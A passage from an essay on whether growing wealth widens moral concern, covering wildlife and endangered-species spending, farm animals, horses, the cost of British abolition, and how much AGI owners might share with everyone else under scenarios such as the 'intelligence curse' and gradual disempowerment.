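With an elasticity of 0.6, the estimated relative value of nature rises about 1.7% a year, which would double it in about 41 years. Some of the remaining forest would then be worth more standing than cleared, but only because so much has already been lost.

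### Where damage falls with income

Some kinds of environmental damage rise as a country begins to industrialise and fall once it is rich. Economists call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for income inequality. Jacobsen and Hanley list the usual explanations: richer economies move from heavy industry into services, they have cleaner technology, and their citizens demand stricter rules.

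Cuts in air pollution are among the best examples of the environment improving as a country grows richer, but they are better evidence that rich voters protect themselves than that they protect wildlife. American emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and damages lungs, have fallen by more than 90% since 1970, although the economy is several times larger. The people who breathe dirty air can vote, and removing the sulphur cost only a small part of what they earned. Fish in formerly acid lakes have benefited too.

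Forests have grown back in many rich countries. By the mid-nineteenth century, farmers had cleared more than half the land in much of New England, but the region is now about four-fifths forest. Cheaper grain from the Midwest and better jobs in the cities made stony hill farms not worth keeping, and few farmers gave up their fields for the sake of wildlife. Economic growth reduced the income people gave up by leaving land unfarmed. Beavers, deer and turkeys returned with the trees, helped by hunting laws and by people who released them.

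The evidence on species is weaker. Jacobsen and Hanley cite a 2005 study by McPherson and Nieswiadomy that compared 113 countries and found signs of the curve in the number of threatened birds and mammals. The study did not follow any country as it grew richer, and a rich country may have few threatened species partly because it lost its most vulnerable ones long ago. Unlike river pollution, extinction cannot be reversed after people become rich. Hunters had wiped out the great auk, a flightless seabird, by the middle of the nineteenth century.

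Rich countries also move some of the damage abroad. *Global biodiversity loss from outsourced deforestation* (2025) measured how much of the range of forest animals was lost when producers cleared forests for products that 24 developed countries consumed between 2001 and 2015. These countries caused much greater losses abroad than at home. Mongabay's *Rich nations fuel global biodiversity loss at disproportionate scale, study finds* (2025) puts the ratio at 15 to 1.

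A country's records can therefore show its forests recovering while its imports cause forests to be cleared elsewhere. But according to Mongabay, rich countries' demand caused 13% of the world's loss of forest habitat outside their own territory, so most of that loss had other causes, including demand in poorer countries.

Even conservation can do harm this way. If a European country turns farmland into a nature reserve and its people eat as much as before, the missing food has to be grown somewhere else. The Cambridge scientist Andrew Balmford and colleagues warn that farming may then expand in places with many more species, according to Mongabay's *Conservation in wealthy nations may worsen global biodiversity loss, study finds* (2025). The amount of harm depends on where the replacement food comes from and how productive that land is.

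### Which American species get the money

The United States publishes unusually detailed figures on its spending to save each species. Under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, federal and state agencies reported spending $834.8 million in the 2022 budget year, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Federal and State Endangered and Threatened Species Expenditures Fiscal Year 2022* (2026). That was about 0.003% of GDP, or $2.50 per American. The table shows where some of the money went, excluding land purchases.

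| Species or group | Spending in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Pacific salmon and steelhead trout | $358 million |
| North Atlantic right whale | $29.4 million |
| Northern spotted owl | $9.1 million |
| West Indian manatee | $8.1 million |
| All protected amphibians | $13.0 million |
| All protected snails, including abalone | $4.2 million |
| All protected spiders | $0.06 million |

Salmon and steelhead received nearly half of the total. The country spent more than $70,000 on each surviving North Atlantic right whale, of which there are fewer than 400. The Virginia fringed mountain snail received $100 in 2020, according to *America spends $1.2 billion a year on endangered species* (Brown and Flesher, 2024). More than 200 protected species received nothing that year. Plants make up more than half of the protected species but received about 2% of the money.

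Metrick and Weitzman (1994), in *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation*, found the same kind of imbalance. Neither a species' risk of extinction nor its genetic uniqueness had much effect on spending, and large, well-known birds and mammals received the most money. They cited the bald eagle, the Florida scrub jay and the grizzly bear as popular animals in relatively little danger. In *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (1996), they found that "visceral" traits such as size mattered far more than scientific ones.

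Borck, in *Decision-Making in Endangered Species Management*, repeated the test with more data, covering vertebrates from 1989 to 1997. Among equally endangered animals of average length, a bird had about a 72% chance of getting government protection, a mammal 59% and an amphibian 17%, although the law required officials to consider only scientific evidence. Among protected species, the more endangered ones received less money. Charm or fame, which his data did not measure, could explain this, as could differences in the cost of saving each species.

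Human interests also affect which animals benefit. Borck found that species received more money if one of their home states had a senator on the subcommittee that controlled the budget. They also received more if they conflicted with economic development. Officials were supposed to use such conflicts only to break ties, but a lowest-priority species with a conflict received more than a highest-priority species without one.

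Salmon have especially powerful supporters. Brown and Flesher note that commercial fishing companies and Native American tribes want the fish back, and some of those tribes have treaty rights to catch them. Hydroelectric dams block the rivers, so recovery is expensive, and the agency that sells the dams' electricity pays for much of it. Nearly half of American spending on endangered species therefore goes to fish that people want to catch and eat. Spending on snails and spiders better shows how much animals get when people neither need them nor find them lovable.

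The law gives even obscure species some protection, because citizens can sue on their behalf. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to save the snail darter, a fish about as long as a finger. Congress exempted the dam from the law the following year, and the reservoir filled. The fish's legal protection, like the treaty rights of the Cherokee, lasted only until it became too inconvenient for those in power. The fish survived because biologists had moved some to other rivers and later found more elsewhere.

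Growing wealth has not recently brought these species more public money. The Fish and Wildlife Service warns against comparing its yearly spending totals because the agencies that report change from year to year, but budgets are easier to compare. The Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for Implementation of the Endangered Species Act Since FY2017* (2026) covers funding for the two agencies that run the programme and for their grants to states and tribes. Added together and adjusted for inflation, this funding fell from about $672 million in 2017 to $642 million in 2025, excluding one-off funds, while the American economy grew by about a fifth. The Fish and Wildlife Service also lost a net 1,538 employees between January 2025 and February 2026.

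### Farm animals

As countries grow richer, their people usually eat more meat. The average person in China ate about 4 kilograms of meat a year in the early 1960s and eats more than 60 today. Worldwide, people killed about 8 billion land animals for food in 1961 and now kill more than 80 billion a year, most of them chickens. That is about a tenfold increase, while world economic output grew roughly eightfold. Farmers also raise and kill roughly 100 billion fish a year, though estimates vary widely.

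The number of animals killed for food has grown faster than the amount of meat because people have switched to smaller animals. It takes more than a hundred chickens to replace the meat from one cow. Americans eat more than three times as much chicken per person as in 1960, so even an American who eats no more meat than their grandparents did probably causes many more animal deaths.

Factory farms keep thousands of animals indoors, close together, and use breeds that grow or lay as fast as possible. The Sentience Institute, a research group that favours wider moral concern, estimates that about three quarters of the world's farmed land animals, and about 99% of those in the United States, live this way. These farms produce meat and eggs more cheaply, so a farmer who spared an animal from these conditions would have to spend more on space and slower growth. They first spread in rich countries,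 which had the capital, cheap feed and demand for meat.

Farmers recover the cost of feed and housing when they sell meat, milk or eggs, but a welfare law can be a transfer, because it makes people pay more for something that mainly benefits the animals. The European Union banned the barest cages for hens from 2012. In 2018, about 63% of California's voters approved a law that bans the sale of eggs, veal and some pork from animals kept in very small spaces. When the pork rules took effect, the prices of the affected cuts rose by about 20% there.

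The richest countries have the strongest animal welfare laws, which is some evidence that wealth helps. But there are limits to what rich voters will pay for. In 2022, about 63% of voters in Switzerland, one of the world's richest countries, rejected a proposal to phase out factory farming over 25 years. The European Commission promised in 2021 that it would propose a ban on all cages by the end of 2023, but it missed that deadline for the proposal. The main American law on humane slaughter dates from 1958, and officials do not apply it to chickens, which are the great majority of the land animals Americans eat.

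Donors worldwide give perhaps $200 million to $300 million a year to groups that work for farm animals, or about a third of a cent for each land animal killed. Americans alone spend around $150 billion a year on their pets. They can be very generous to animals, but their generosity depends far more on whether an animal is a companion or food than on what it can feel, since pigs are probably at least as intelligent as dogs.

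Demand for meat may not keep growing with income, since it tends to level off once people can eat as much as they like. Germans ate roughly 15% less meat per person in 2023 than in 2018. If meat made without animals becomes cheaper and tastes as good, people could switch to it while giving up almost nothing, and even those who care little about farm animals might stop eating them. This would help future animals mainly because farmers would not breed them.

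### Horses after the tractor and the car

Horses lost most of their economic value within a human lifetime. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around the First World War, when they pulled ploughs, wagons and city delivery carts. By 1960, after tractors, trucks and cars had taken over this work, about 3 million were left. American income per person more than doubled over the same period.

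Much of the fall came from owners breeding fewer foals as older animals died. Owners also sold many horses for slaughter, and factories turned them into pet food, fertiliser and glue. Keeping them all would have been expensive, since growing their feed had taken about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland. The country could have afforded to let its idle horses live out their lives, but few owners wanted to pay for animals whose work no longer covered their upkeep.

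Horse numbers later recovered because richer Americans wanted to ride for pleasure. The American Horse Council, an industry group, estimated the population at 9.2 million in the mid-2000s and 6.7 million in 2023. These figures are not fully comparable with the older ones, which by 1960 left out many animals kept off farms, but the population is still about a quarter of its peak. Most of today's horses probably have easier lives than a cart horse did in 1900. Wealth made this possible, but it benefited the kinds of horse that people enjoy and few of the heavy breeds that had done the hardest work.

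Affection has also changed how Americans treat horses they no longer want. The last American horse slaughterhouses closed in 2007 after public campaigns, although dealers still send some horses to Mexico and Canada for slaughter. In 1971 Congress protected wild horses on public land in the West. Officials remove some to limit damage to pasture, and the government now keeps more than 60,000 in pens and on rented grassland, which costs over $100 million a year. These horses do no work, and most will never have an owner. The government spends several times more on feeding them than all federal and state agencies reported spending on endangered amphibians.

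### Counting what people take from animals

Conservation spending minus harmful finance does not equal the net transfer to wildlife, because neither figure measures what happens to the animals. Population sizes are a better guide. UNEP cites an estimate by the conservation group WWF that monitored wildlife populations have declined by an average of 73% since 1970. This figure averages the percentage changes in each population, so it does not mean that 73% of all wild animals have disappeared. Some populations have grown, but the overall trend is clearly downward. Livestock mammals now together weigh about thirty times as much as wild land mammals.

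People give wildlife more than they used to, and perhaps a larger share of their income. But during the richest decades in history, wildlife as a whole has lost far more from people taking its habitat than it has gained from these gifts. Without conservation the losses would have been worse, and species such as the California condor would probably have died out in the wild for good.

Whether growing wealth reduces the total suffering of farm animals depends on how many are kept as well as how each is treated. Suppose a country keeps 10 million hens and passes a law that cuts each hen's suffering by a third. If richer consumers later want twice as many eggs and farmers keep 20 million hens, total suffering is a third higher than before the law, even though each hen suffers less.

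The growth in the number of farm animals is more likely to be a loss for them than a benefit, because most are chickens in factory farms. Some people would object that farm animals owe their lives to the demand for meat, so even a short life could be a gift. That argument is reasonable for a cow that spends several good years on pasture, but much less persuasive for a chicken that lives only six or seven weeks and whose legs can barely carry its weight.

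Great whales are one of the few groups of animals that people have largely stopped exploiting. Whalers killed nearly 3 million of them in the twentieth century. By the time governments voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced most uses of whale oil, and there were too few large whales left for hunting to pay well. Campaigners had also persuaded much of the public that killing whales was wrong. Humpbacks have since recovered strongly in several oceans. Norway, which gives a larger share of its income in foreign aid than any other country, objected to the ban and still kills several hundred minke whales a year.

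## Whether wealth widens moral concern

The campaigners who persuaded much of the public that killing whales was wrong raised α, the weight a giver puts on the recipient. Life in a rich or growing society might also raise α by making people care about more beings. Wealth would then increase generosity in two ways, by leaving people with more to spare and by changing what they want to do with it.

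### Three theories

In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, the economist Benjamin Friedman (2006) argues that societies usually become more tolerant, fairer and more democratic when living standards rise for most of their people. He thinks even a rich country can turn intolerant once many of its citizens stop getting ahead. His explanation, in *Economic Growth and the Moral Society*, is that people judge their incomes by comparing them with their own past incomes and with other people's. People whose living standards have risen worry less about living better than their neighbours, so they have less reason to hold others back.

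The political scientist Ronald Inglehart thought the level of wealth mattered more and changed values slowly. He argued from the 1970s onwards that people who grow up taking food and safety for granted care less about money and order and more about freedom and self-expression. They mostly keep these priorities for life, so a society's values change as secure generations replace insecure ones. Security also makes outsiders seem less threatening.

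In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer put more weight on reasoning. Humans evolved to care about relatives and about those who return favours. But people who have to defend their conduct to a group cannot just say that it benefits them, so they appeal to reasons that others could accept. Somebody can then ask why those reasons should apply only to their own tribe or species. On this view, wealth helps only indirectly, for example by paying for schools.

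| | What widens concern | What should happen if a rich country stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Rising incomes for most people | It becomes less tolerant within years |
| Inglehart | Growing up in material security | It stays tolerant while the young still feel secure |
| Singer | Having to give impartial reasons | Concern can keep widening if people are free to argue |

### Growth or the level of wealth

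Friedman's main recent example is the United States, where the typical family's income barely rose between the early 1970s and the early 1990s. Hostility to immigrants revived in those years, white supremacist groups became more active, and opponents forced a retreat from programmes that favoured Black Americans in hiring and education. Friedman thinks much of this eased once broad growth returned in the mid-1990s.

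Other periods fit Friedman's argument less well. The American economy grew fast for most of the 1920s, yet the Ku Klux Klan gained millions of members and Congress shut out most immigrants from southern and eastern Europe. Farmers did badly, so Friedman could answer that growth was not broad enough, but he could say the same of almost any boom. The Great Depression, which he accepts as an exception, produced the New Deal and its pensions. More recently, Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 40% of Americans in 2009 to 53% in 2011, while the typical household's income was falling. Canada tripled its spending on Indigenous peoples in a decade when income per person hardly grew.

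China is a harder case for Friedman because he made a forecast about it. When he wrote, Chinese living standards had risen fivefold since 1978, and he expected greater political freedom to follow if growth continued. Incomes have since more than tripled, and most of the population has gained. But the government has become more repressive, and from 2017 it detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims.

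Better data support Inglehart's theory. In surveys of six western European countries around 1970, people who put order and stable prices first outnumbered those who put free speech and a say in government first by about four to one. By the early 2000s the two groups were roughly equal, and much of the change came from younger generations replacing older ones, as he had predicted. His list of goals included fighting rising prices, so some of the shift reflects inflation rather than deeper values. Countries with the same income also differ a great deal. Japan has been rich for half a century but has never recognised more than about 300 people as refugees in a single year.

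These surveys mainly measure tolerance, which requires less sacrifice than generosity. A majority gives up almost nothing when it lets gay couples marry, but it has to pay for aid. While the values that Inglehart studied were spreading through western Europe and North America, the share of income that donor countries gave in aid fell. Even if security does raise α, the effect has been easiest to see where people had to give up almost nothing.

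### What ending the slave trade cost Britain

The British campaign against slavery is a better test of costly concern. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to free most of the empire's slaves, and the navy spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave ships. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape (1999) call the campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimated each kind of loss to Britain as an average share of national income from 1808 to 1867.

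| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices for consumers | 0.24% |
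| Total as Kaufmann and Pape give it | 1.78% |

The rows actually add up to 1.95%, but that discrepancy matters less than how they count lost trade, which makes up about three quarters of the cost. If they include the full value of that trade, they overstate the loss, because merchants could use their ships and money elsewhere. The compensation figure is easier to check. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts the payment at about 5% of one year's GDP, or 0.08% a year over sixty years.

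Kaufmann and Pape compare their total for Britain's campaign against the slave trade with modern foreign aid, which averaged 0.33% of donors' income between 1975 and 1996. By that comparison, Britain was more than five times as generous, at a time when its income per person was roughly a tenth of today's. But aid figures count money that governments hand over. Britain's comparable spending, on suppression and compensation, was 0.14% of its income, less than half the share that modern donors gave. Most of the rest was profit that Britain gave up by not selling people or trading with those who exploited them.

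Giving up that income still took unusual commitment, and about 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mostly of disease. At the peak, around 1850, more than 14% of the navy's ships were hunting slave ships. According to Marginal Revolution, the patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. That was a small part of the trade, which carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850. The largest remaining market closed only when Brazil banned imports in 1850, after British warships entered its harbours and burned slave ships.

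### Whether slavery was already failing

The sacrifice would have been much smaller if slavery had already become unprofitable. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against the slave trade because its Caribbean colonies were in economic decline. Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that British slavery was near the height of its value in 1807 and that public pressure forced the government to damage the country's economy.

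The trade figures support Drescher. British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. Decline came after abolition, when sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter over 35 years while output in competing slave economies more than tripled.

The economic historian Barbara Solow defended Williams in a 2012 exchange in The New York Review of Books. She cited research by David Ryden showing that London's warehouses were full of sugar nobody would buy and that planters were begging Parliament for help. The historian David Brion Davis answered that Napoleon's war had disrupted exports, and that Britain was supplying a larger share of the Atlantic sugar market in 1806–07 than ever before. A glut might help explain why planters were weak in one year, but it cannot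 explain why Britain went on paying for sixty years while its competitors grew rich on slave labour.

Williams's account fits 1833 somewhat better, because Parliament freed the slaves when their owners had less leverage than before. By then the abolition of the slave trade had shrunk the sugar colonies' share of the market, and Kaufmann and Pape put the planters' firm supporters in the House of Commons at no more than 19, down from at least 35 in the mid-1820s.

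Slavery had also helped make Britain rich. Heblich, Redding and Voth estimate in *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* that wealth from slavery raised national income by about as much as a decade of economic growth. For most of the eighteenth century, Britain's prosperity and its slave trade grew together.

### Religion and the balance of parties

Most Britons already considered slavery wrong by the middle of the eighteenth century, but hardly anyone tried to stop it before the 1780s. A historian interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* describes a gap between holding a principle and feeling compelled to act on it. Kaufmann and Pape think religion moved people to act. The core of the abolition movement was Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who worshipped outside the Church of England and suffered legal penalties for it. They saw slavery,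 the aristocracy and the official Church as parts of the same corruption.

The Dissenters also expected God to punish England for the slave trade, and many thought the punishment had begun with the loss of the American colonies in 1783. Enslaved people had little power over British voters, but the Dissenters believed that God would use his power on their behalf. Some of the British concern for enslaved people was therefore fear of what would happen to Britain. That concern could still be sincere. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa.

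The three largest groups of Dissenters made up only about 3.5% of adults in 1807 and 6% in the mid-1830s. They won because they were well organised and because both main parties needed them. Abolishing the slave trade in 1807 let an unpopular ruling class show that it listened to the public without giving up power at home. The Reform Act of 1832 then gave Dissenters about a fifth of the electorate, a share often large enough to decide which party governed. In 1833 they helped to collect nearly 1.5 million signatures for emancipation, almost twice the number of voters.

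Enslaved people put pressure on Parliament too. After they revolted in Jamaica in 1831, planters' militias killed hundreds of Black people and burned Baptist and Methodist churches, which turned more of the British public against the planters.

None of this followed a period of rising living standards. The crisis that brought the reformers to power grew out of a depression and two bad harvests between 1829 and 1831. Moral concern also widened unevenly. A year after voting for emancipation, the same Parliament passed the New Poor Law, which cut relief for England's own poor. Working-class radicals complained that abolitionists cared more about slaves abroad than about exploited workers at home.

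Even the abolitionist movement could make people pay only so much. Import duties that kept out foreign slave-grown sugar cost British consumers at least £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846, though they also protected British planters. Abolitionists helped to bring down a government that tried to remove the duties in 1841. Five years later Parliament gave in to the demand for cheap sugar, and Brazil and Cuba bought more slaves to grow it.

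### Who received the money

*The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) reports that the government borrowed £15 million of the slave owners' £20 million from a group of financiers and paid the rest in government stock. More than 800,000 people became legally free, so owners received about £25 for each. The law also let owners keep the freed people working without pay for up to six more years as "apprentices", which in effect made this unpaid labour part of the owners' compensation. Another mass campaign ended apprenticeship in 1838. According to Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan*, the Act also left out some territories, including India.

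Most abolitionists had opposed compensation because they did not accept that a person could be property. Kaufmann and Pape say it passed because upper-class MPs feared that refusing it would set a precedent against property of any kind. Marginal Revolution defends compensation as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. That may be right about paying the owners, since they could have blocked or delayed the law, but it does not explain why Parliament paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. Sympathy for the enslaved did not win them compensation because they lacked the owners' leverage.

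### Rich societies that persecuted minorities

Wealth also makes some wrongs more profitable. The American South was rich by the standards of 1860, at least for its white population, and it held nearly four million people in slavery. Their market value was around $3 billion, more than the country had invested in railways and factories combined. When Parliament banned the slave trade, sugar from the British West Indies was worth about 4% of Britain's national income. Emancipation would have cost Southern slaveholders far more relative to their income, and ending slavery there took a war.

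Germany in the 1930s was one of the world's most educated and industrially advanced countries. Friedman's theory helps explain how the Nazis came to power, since they won few votes before the Depression. But persecution grew worse as the economy recovered. The Nazis stripped Jews of citizenship in 1935, and by the November pogrom of 1938 Germany had almost full employment. The mass murder of Jews began in 1941. The recovery increased the government's capacity to kill by making it more popular and better armed.

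Democracies have done less terrible things for similar reasons. In 1942 the United States forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, into camps while wartime production was ending a decade of unemployment. Courts and elections were still working, and the Supreme Court upheld the policy in 1944.

### Beings who have left the circle

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern argues that the history of an expanding moral circle is selective, because people count the groups it has come to include and forget those it has dropped. Ancient Greeks consulted gods before going to war and gave them land, food and works of art. Many societies made offerings to their ancestors and tended their graves. People in many places once held snakes and other animals sacred. Views on the unborn have moved back and forth, and anyone who believes a fetus is a person will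 see the millions of abortions each year as a huge contraction of the circle.

An obvious objection to treating the loss of concern for gods as moral narrowing is that people stopped believing in them, so nobody real has lost anything. Gwern anticipates this with an argument from C. S. Lewis, who said that modern people deserve no moral credit for sparing witches, because they do not believe that witches exist. If a change in factual belief does not count as narrowing, then some of what looks like widening may not count either. Yet such changes matter a great deal to whoever loses by them, and a society that wants to stop caring about a group can persuade itself that the group feels nothing.

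People thought that the gods and ancestors, unlike slaves, could send plague or ruin a family. When they stopped fearing that, the offerings mostly stopped too, which supports the case for leverage. Gwern similarly suspects that the United States would lose its mercy towards traitors if it were in real danger. It has not executed anyone for treason in decades, but it is so secure that a traitor can do it little harm. Security of this kind does make people behave better, as Inglehart would expect, but partly because behaving well then requires little sacrifice.

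### Attitudes to distant people now

Recent surveys show that many people care about those abroad but readily put other priorities first. In a Pew survey in spring 2025, 83% of Americans said their country should provide medicine to people in developing countries, and 78% said it should provide food and clothing. The US government was making deep cuts to aid at the time. In Britain, about two thirds of people polled by YouGov that February supported cutting aid to pay for defence.

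Some opposition to foreign aid apparently comes from overestimating how much the country spends on it. The health research group KFF found in early 2025 that Americans thought, on average, that aid took 26% of the federal budget, when the true figure was about 1%. Initially, 58% said the country spent too much on aid, but only 34% said so after hearing the real figure.

Opinion on migrants can change much faster than wealth does. Gallup found that the share of Americans who wanted less immigration fell from 55% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Income per person hardly changed between the two surveys, but border crossings fell sharply and a new government began mass deportations. Ipsos found in 2025 that about two thirds of people across 29 countries supported the right to seek safety abroad, while a majority suspected that many applicants were not really refugees.

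The richest countries are not always the most welcoming. Gallup's 2019 index of how readily people accept migrants placed Sierra Leone, Burkina Faso and Chad among the ten most accepting countries, along with Canada and Sweden. Hungary and Croatia, which are many times richer than the three African countries, were near the bottom. Low- and middle-income countries also shelter about 70% of the world's refugees, though mainly because most people who flee a war stay in a neighboring country.

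### How easily abolition could have failed

Levels of wealth do not predict when Britain, the Netherlands and France abolished slavery, or when France restored it. The Netherlands was about as rich as Britain around 1800 and also owned sugar colonies, but it had no mass movement against slavery and did not abolish it in Suriname until 1863, thirty years after Britain's law. France abolished slavery during its revolution, restored it under Napoleon in 1802 and abolished it again after another revolution in 1848.

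The timing of British abolition depended on luck. The Commons narrowly rejected abolition bills in six years between 1795 and 1805, when the French Revolution had made any reform look dangerous. The 1807 bill passed under a coalition that fell within weeks over an unrelated dispute about Catholics. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, adds that victory at Trafalgar had removed the threat of invasion, and that Parliament did not want the United States to take the credit by banning slave imports first. Abolition had enough support that it would probably have come eventually, but a delay of even ten years would have put hundreds of thousands more people on British slave ships.

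Wealth probably helped. Britain's growing towns produced the shopkeepers and craftsmen who filled the Dissenting chapels and had the money and education to run a national campaign. Today, people who feel secure are more likely to accept outsiders, at least when doing so requires little sacrifice. But prosperity did not determine which cause the Dissenters took up or whether a government needed their votes. If they had cared only about their own legal rights, the same prosperous towns could have kept selling shackles and cheap guns to slave traders for another generation.

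## What the record predicts if people own the AI

British abolitionists had votes that governments needed. Suppose instead that AGI takes over most people's work and reliably obeys its owners. They would be richer than any elite in history, and everyone else would depend heavily on what the owners chose to share.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect the owners to share little. They begin by arguing that most of the income should go to a few AI companies, the states where they are based, and the suppliers of their chips, robots and electricity, because building powerful AI takes immense capital. This is plausible but leaves out that anyone with savings can buy shares in some of these companies. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Open Thread 415* (2026) that $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million if the economy grew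 a hundredfold and share prices kept pace. But most of the world's people own no shares.

Drago and Laine then claim that states and companies invest in people because it brings in taxes or profits, or because people can threaten their hold on power, and not "out of the goodness of their heart". The record supports a weaker claim, that goodwill exists but is usually small. The Crown left the Robinson treaty payment at $4 for well over a century while it grew rich from the land. But rich countries also pay for HIV drugs abroad and for the lifelong care of people with severe disabilities, and self-interest explains only part of this. In foreign aid and private charity, goodwill has usually been worth between 0.1% and 2% of the giver's income.

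If people's work no longer brings in money, governments will have to rely on taxes from AI companies. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse is taking hold when rich countries' budgets start to resemble those of oil states. Oil states are a useful comparison, but they do not all neglect their people, as the contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea shows. They also still need some people to run the wells, ministries and army, so they are a milder case than the one Drago and Laine describe.

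Competition between states could make matters worse, because a country that taxes its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind one that does not. Suppose states start with equal economies, reinvest whatever they do not give away, and grow at a rate proportional to the share they reinvest. By the time a state that gives nothing has doubled its economy 16 times, the economy of a state that gives away 2% of its income would be about 20% smaller, and that of a state that gives away 25% would be about 94% smaller. Such competition would threaten a modern welfare state much more than a modest payment to everyone, though even a 20% gap could matter in a war.

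People might still frighten their rulers into paying, as Omanis did. Drago and Laine doubt that this would work again. They argue that AI could detect nearly every plot, cheap drones could defeat an uprising, and rulers who gave in could return to repression later. Oman fits that last point less well, since the schools and clinics it built outlived the rebellion. But a ruler who faced no threat would have less reason to keep such services open.

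Drago and Laine therefore think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but fairly strong democracies did not. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more optimistic about existing institutions. It compares today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industry was pushing wages down and concentrating wealth, but wrongly expected a crisis. Property rights, free contracts and elections kept the early industrial countries from the worst outcomes.

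England's history supports part of that argument, since workers did eventually gain votes, unions and pensions. But they gained these when employers needed their labour and governments needed them as soldiers. Parliament also cut relief for the poor sharply in 1834, under much the same property laws and free contracts. *How to make the future better* warns that even democracies could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies. This remains untested, because every democracy so far has needed its people to work and fight.

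### Losing influence without anyone taking it

People could also lose out without any owner deciding to neglect them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that markets and governments serve people fairly well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because neither can function without people. American workers receive about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so companies mostly make money by hiring people and selling to them. If AI did the work, most people would lose the wages that now make it profitable to grow coffee or build houses for them.

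No step in this process requires bad intentions. A company that has people check every decision its AI makes may lose customers to one that doesn't. Students may stop learning skills they expect AI to replace, which makes employers turn to AI sooner. Companies that profit from the change can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder for voters to slow the change.

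In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well on shares or public payments but lose their say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is booming. Something similar happened to American horses after farmers got tractors and put most of the land that had grown horse feed to other uses.

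The forecast assumes that nothing interrupts the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they combine steady technical progress with a gradual loss of human power. Riots, a financial crash or a change of government could interrupt this while people still have some leverage. Britain's welfare laws did not come from a smooth trend either.

A more relaxed reply is that the forecast is right but the outcome would not be so bad. Hardly anyone today has any influence over the economy, technology or national politics. One vote almost never decides an election, and if one worker quits, the employer hires another. Most people are reasonably happy anyway, because they care more about their families, friends and hobbies. The descendants of European aristocrats no longer have their families' political power, but they have antibiotics and central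 heating and live better than their ancestors did.

This reply is right that people can live well without personal influence, but it overlooks the influence they have together. A politician can ignore any one pensioner but not ten million of them, which is why a pensioner who has never affected an election still gets a pension. The aristocrats also kept legal rights and often a lot of property, and they became voters like everyone else. Indigenous peoples in the United States lost their power under much worse conditions, and they lost nearly all their land with it. The reply is therefore strongest if most people keep property that somebody will protect, or if the new owners are generous.

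### How far a small share would go

Optimists argue that a tiny share of an enormous fortune would be enough to support everyone. Alexander calculates that owners or governments could keep everyone as well off as they are today by redistributing 1% of the economy if it grew a hundredfold, or 0.0001% if it grew a millionfold. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), Alexander adds that the same reasoning would hold even if a few oligarchs owned everything. His example is Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

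The same calculation works for any share and any growth factor. Average income worldwide is now about $14,000 a year. If the owners received all future income and divided the share they gave equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get:

yearly payment = share given × growth factor × $14,000

The table uses three shares from the record: the 0.2% or so of national income that rich governments are on course to give in foreign aid, the 2% or so of GDP that Americans give to charity, and the 10% that Amodei has pledged.

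| Share given | Economy grows 10-fold | Economy grows 100-fold | Economy grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $280 | $2,800 | $28,000 |
| 2% | $2,800 | $28,000 | $280,000 |
| 10% | $14,000 | $140,000 | $1,400,000 |

With a hundredfold rise in income, even the share that goes to foreign aid would lift everyone out of the worst poverty, and the charity share would pay twice today's average income. With a tenfold rise, only the 10% share would match today's average. These figures assume that each share stays constant, but foreign aid has grown by at most about 0.77% for each 1% rise in donors' income. At that rate, a hundredfold rise would increase aid only 35-fold, and the payment at the top of the middle column would fall from $2,800 to just under $1,000.

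Another version of the calculation counts only the wealth of American billionaires. If 1% of it went to foreigners, their wealth would have to double 16 times, or grow roughly 70,000-fold, to give everyone on Earth about $500,000. With the same growth, a share of 0.2% would give each person about $100,000, 2% would give $1 million and 10% would give $5 million. These payments are large almost entirely because of the assumed growth. If the billionaires' wealth grew a hundredfold instead, 1% of it would give each person a single payment of about $750.

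### If land and energy become expensive

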